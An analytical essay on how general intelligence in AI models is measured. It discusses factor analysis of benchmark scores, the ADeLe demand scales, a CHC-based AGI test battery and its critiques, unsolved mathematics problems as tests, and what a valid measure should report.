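Psychologists can't observe intelligence directly, so they look for it in the pattern of scores across many tests. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use *factor analysis* to search for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain these correlations. Researchers have applied it to AI by treating each model as a test-taker.

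*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that a single weighted total, chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible, accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in 19 models' scores on five tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The share would be the same if every two of the five tests had a correlation of 0.875, because (1 + 4 × 0.875)/5 = 0.9. Nineteen models is a small sample, however, and two tests in the paper's wider set, one of programming and one of difficult general knowledge, had a correlation of only 0.04.

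Larger analyses also find a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten tests and found one factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a general factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation across 12 tests. The average correlation between a test and that factor was 0.81.

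Such a factor may not be a shared ability. Imagine ten separate skills, each of which improves when a company spends more on training. If spending accounts for three quarters of the variation in each skill and unrelated causes account for the rest, the correlation between any two skills is 0.75. A single reasoning mechanism that contributed to all ten could produce the same correlations. Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people for over a century. Charles Spearman took the correlations as evidence of one general ability, while Godfrey Thomson showed that they would also arise if each test drew on an overlapping selection of many small abilities. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) cites this dispute in arguing against using test scores as a proxy for general intelligence.

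Model size explains part of the variation in the common factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews the earlier studies and reports that the number of parameters accounted for 25 per cent of the variation in the general factor from the 12 tests. In another study, of 29 models, the logarithm of the number of parameters had a correlation of 0.70 with the largest factor, which means it accounted for about half of that factor's variation. Scale may account for a larger share than these figures suggest, because parameter count is a rough measure of scale that leaves out the amount of training data.

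A better test would compare models trained with equal resources, or train a model on one skill and see whether its other skills improve. Boglioni and colleagues did a related check using partial correlations, which followed no stable pattern, but they covered only one type of task. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes another refinement, the *bifactor model*, which divides the variation on each question between a general factor and a separate factor for its benchmark. This shows how much a benchmark adds to the others, but not what the general factor is.

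The number of factors also depends on which models and tests go into the analysis. The study of 29 models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors, interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The ADeLe Team, researchers who propose an alternative to factor analysis, contrasts this with a study that found one factor and an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that found two. The team also points out that an ability produces no factor if every model has it or every model lacks it, because it then causes no differences in scores. For example, if no model can remember anything from one day to the next, a factor could account for 90 per cent of the variation in scores without reflecting this shared weakness.

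The choice of tests has a similar effect. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* takes its strong common factor as a sign that many popular tests measure the same thing. A common factor is therefore evidence that models would rank similarly on similar tests, but it doesn't show how they would do on a task unlike any of them.

### Scales that predict success on other tests

Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), starts from the questions instead of the differences between models. It rates every question on 18 scales, from 0, meaning the question does not require the ability, to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person, both of which make any question harder.

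Each level has a written description with examples, which GPT-4o used to rate the 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a level for each. GPT-4o's ratings scored an average of 0.86 against theirs on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has an even chance of success, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. In the 2025 preprint of the study, Zhou and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower its average to below 40 per cent but leave its ability at 4.3. Adding other models to the study would not change its ability either, though it could change the result of a factor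 analysis.

The scales can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters scores 90.5 per cent on GSM8K but 13.3 per cent on the harder version of OlymMATH, although both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning are 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K question requires levels of 2, 1 and 0, while a typical question from the harder test requires levels of about 4 or even 5. The model can evidently reason up to a certain level, so saying simply that it can or can't reason is misleading.

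Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to assess the construct validity of the benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if the level its questions required was at least 2 on average, with a standard deviation of at least 1. They counted it as specific if the average level was below 2 for every ability it was not meant to test. No benchmark did well on both. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning was sensitive only to knowledge of the applied and social sciences. SciBench, a test of scientific problem-solving, was sensitive to two of the five abilities it is meant to test. The sensitivity criterion is debatable, since a benchmark that contained only very hard logic problems would fail it because the required level varied too little, although a high score would be good evidence of logical ability.

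It matters more whether the scales predict anything. For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to estimate, from a question's ratings, the probability that the model would answer correctly. One measure of how good these estimates are, the *AUROC*, is the probability that the program gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, as does using the model's average accuracy as the estimate for every question.

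The average AUROC was 0.84 for new questions from tasks the program had trained on, 0.81 for tasks left out of its training, and 0.75 for whole benchmarks left out. The estimated probabilities were off by about 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, respectively. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new tasks (0.79), and its predictions worsened much more on new benchmarks. The preprint attributes the decline on new benchmarks mainly to gaps in the data, because the twenty benchmarks do not cover every combination of demands and few of the questions were hard enough for the best models.

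These results answer part of the sceptical argument, because they show that performance on some tests can predict success on others. But although the left-out tasks were new to the program that made the predictions, the language models may have trained on any of the 20 benchmarks, and the rating for unusualness only partly checks for this. ADeLe therefore predicts how well a model will do on a task without showing how much of its success comes from generalization.

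Good prediction also does not prove that the 18 scales correspond to separate abilities. In the preprint, six of the dimensions predict almost as well as the full set, and the ADeLe Team writes that the initial choice of dimensions is not that important. Some of the predictive success may arise because certain questions are harder for every model.

The 15 models are also old by now (the strongest is OpenAI's o1), and newer ones need scales that go well above level 5. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes defining a question's level as minus the logarithm of the share of the world's population that could answer it. With base 10, a question that one person in a thousand could answer has level 3, and one that one in a million could answer has level 6. This gives the levels a clear meaning, but the shares are estimates, which a language model makes by adjusting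 the results of the people who took the test.

### A test battery based on human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure it, they adapt the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on a century of factor analysis to divide human intelligence into broad abilities. Their test battery covers ten abilities, worth ten points each.

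| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Of these abilities, on-the-spot reasoning (solving new problems that learned habits can't handle) and long-term memory storage (retaining what one has recently learned) concern unfamiliar situations most directly. Together they make up 20 of the 100 points, so a system could score 80 without either. The total measures the range of a system's human-like skills, which is one part of generality, much more than its ability to handle unforeseen situations.

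The battery lists tasks to test, with examples, rather than a fixed set of questions. Evaluators can therefore write new questions each time, which makes it harder to train for particular answers. But different evaluators may arrive at different totals, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system with 90 points and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for the complete lack of another. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages that penalize imbalance to different degrees, then averages over the family. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 per cent, the total that Fourati uses, to 24 per cent, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

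The objection to simple averaging is reasonable, but these lower figures depend on an arbitrary choice. One member of the family is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A single zero would make it zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With the scores in the table, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 10 per cent if that number is a millionth of a percentage point and 39 per cent if it is one percentage point, although no memory test could distinguish two such small scores.

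Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticizes equal weighting because it counts memory and speed equally, even though a slow system can still learn while one that retains nothing can't build on experience. Reynolds's illustrative weights, drawn mostly from research on people, include 14 per cent for reasoning, 7 for long-term memory storage and 6 for speed. They would raise GPT-5's total from 57 to 64, because the abilities it is good at would count for more and long-term memory storage, which it lacks, would count for even less. Weights based on human data therefore don't necessarily lower a machine's score for the weaknesses that matter most in machines.

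Reynolds's other proposal is more useful for measuring generalization. Reynolds would teach a system something new, start a fresh session after a delay, and test whether the system has retained what it was taught. A single test session can't show whether a model that scores 70 per cent on a set of problems today would score 30 per cent on similar ones tomorrow.

Results also depend on which aids the evaluators allow. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outside search tools and very long prompts as ways to hide a weak memory. The LessWrong forum post *a bad definition of agi* replies that writing out a chain of reasoning also uses a strength to make up for a weakness, yet the evaluators allowed it. The post objects more broadly that the battery is based on the idea that a mind must be a single unit, like a human one, and would exclude an intelligent system made of several simple parts. Because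 there is no neutral way to decide what belongs to the system, it makes sense to report scores with and without each aid, as ARC Prize does with its two harnesses.

A more basic problem is that the ten abilities come from patterns in human scores. A good result on a short memory test is evidence of wider abilities in people because researchers have found that the two are correlated. Nobody has shown that they are correlated in the same way in machines, and the factor analyses of language models found one to three factors, not ten.

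### Unsolved problems as a test

An unsolved problem has no known solution that could leak into a model's training data. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which contained solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them within a day because of errors. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them. The number of attempts is essential for interpreting this result, since 372 problems out of 400 would be 93 per cent.

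The results are strong evidence that the model can do more than repeat what it has read. Some problems may have been open only because few people had tried them, and a solution occasionally turns up in an overlooked paper, but these explanations are very unlikely to account for hundreds of results. OpenAI's staff also could not have built in the solutions, because they did not have them. Chollet's standard is that tasks should be new to a system's developers, and unsolved problems meet it better than any test whose designer knows the answers.

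However, the type of task was familiar. Developers have trained models on mathematics for years, partly because a program can check many of the answers. The problems required new ideas within a known type of work, but they provide no evidence about how the same model would run a shop, learn a new instrument or handle a task without a clear standard of success.

Unsolved problems also don't allow a fair comparison with people. A problem gets onto a list of them because people have failed to solve it, so the human score is zero by construction. A list of tasks that every AI system had failed would favour people in the same way. The 9 per cent is also specific to this list and can't serve as a baseline for later models. Once the solutions are public, the solved problems can't be reused as a test, and the remaining ones are those this model failed to solve.

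Learning efficiency is a separate matter. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. If the unsuccessful attempts took as long, the whole project used the equivalent of about 12,000 hours, or 32 for each problem with a published result. Both figures measure computation, not experience in Chollet's sense. The model had presumably learned from much of the mathematical literature beforehand, and nobody has measured how much of it the model needed.

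### What a valid measure must report

Anyone who claims to have measured broad generalization should state the scope of the claim, including who wrote the tasks. Aguilera Briones points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions. If the claim covers tasks from any team of designers, the independent examples are the teams. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating average performance to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence would then require 185 randomly chosen teams. No existing test uses nearly that many, so for now such claims should be limited to the sources that supplied the tasks.

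The report should describe prior exposure by stating whether the test questions or close copies were in the training data, and whether the developers knew the format and trained for it. If the company keeps this secret, the report should list exposure as "unknown". A score from a model with unknown exposure can still help a customer choose a product, but it is weak evidence of generalization.

It should also state how much experience the system used during the test, such as the number of examples, actions and attempts, and report computation separately. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, unlike most tests. Scores after one, ten and a hundred examples would be even better, because they would show whether a system learns quickly or starts with more knowledge.

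The harness belongs in the report as well, including the tools, the memory and any instructions written for the particular test.

Finally, the measure has to predict success on tasks outside the test. Researchers could check this by estimating a model's abilities from existing tests, then publishing predictions of how it will do on tasks that other people have written in secret. They would then run the model and compare its results with these predictions, and with simpler ones based only on how hard each task is for people. ADeLe already does this for benchmarks left out of its data, but those benchmarks were public before the study. Using secret tasks would also test the sceptical argument. If training for a test has made its scores meaningless, models trained this way should do worse on the new tasks than their scores predict.
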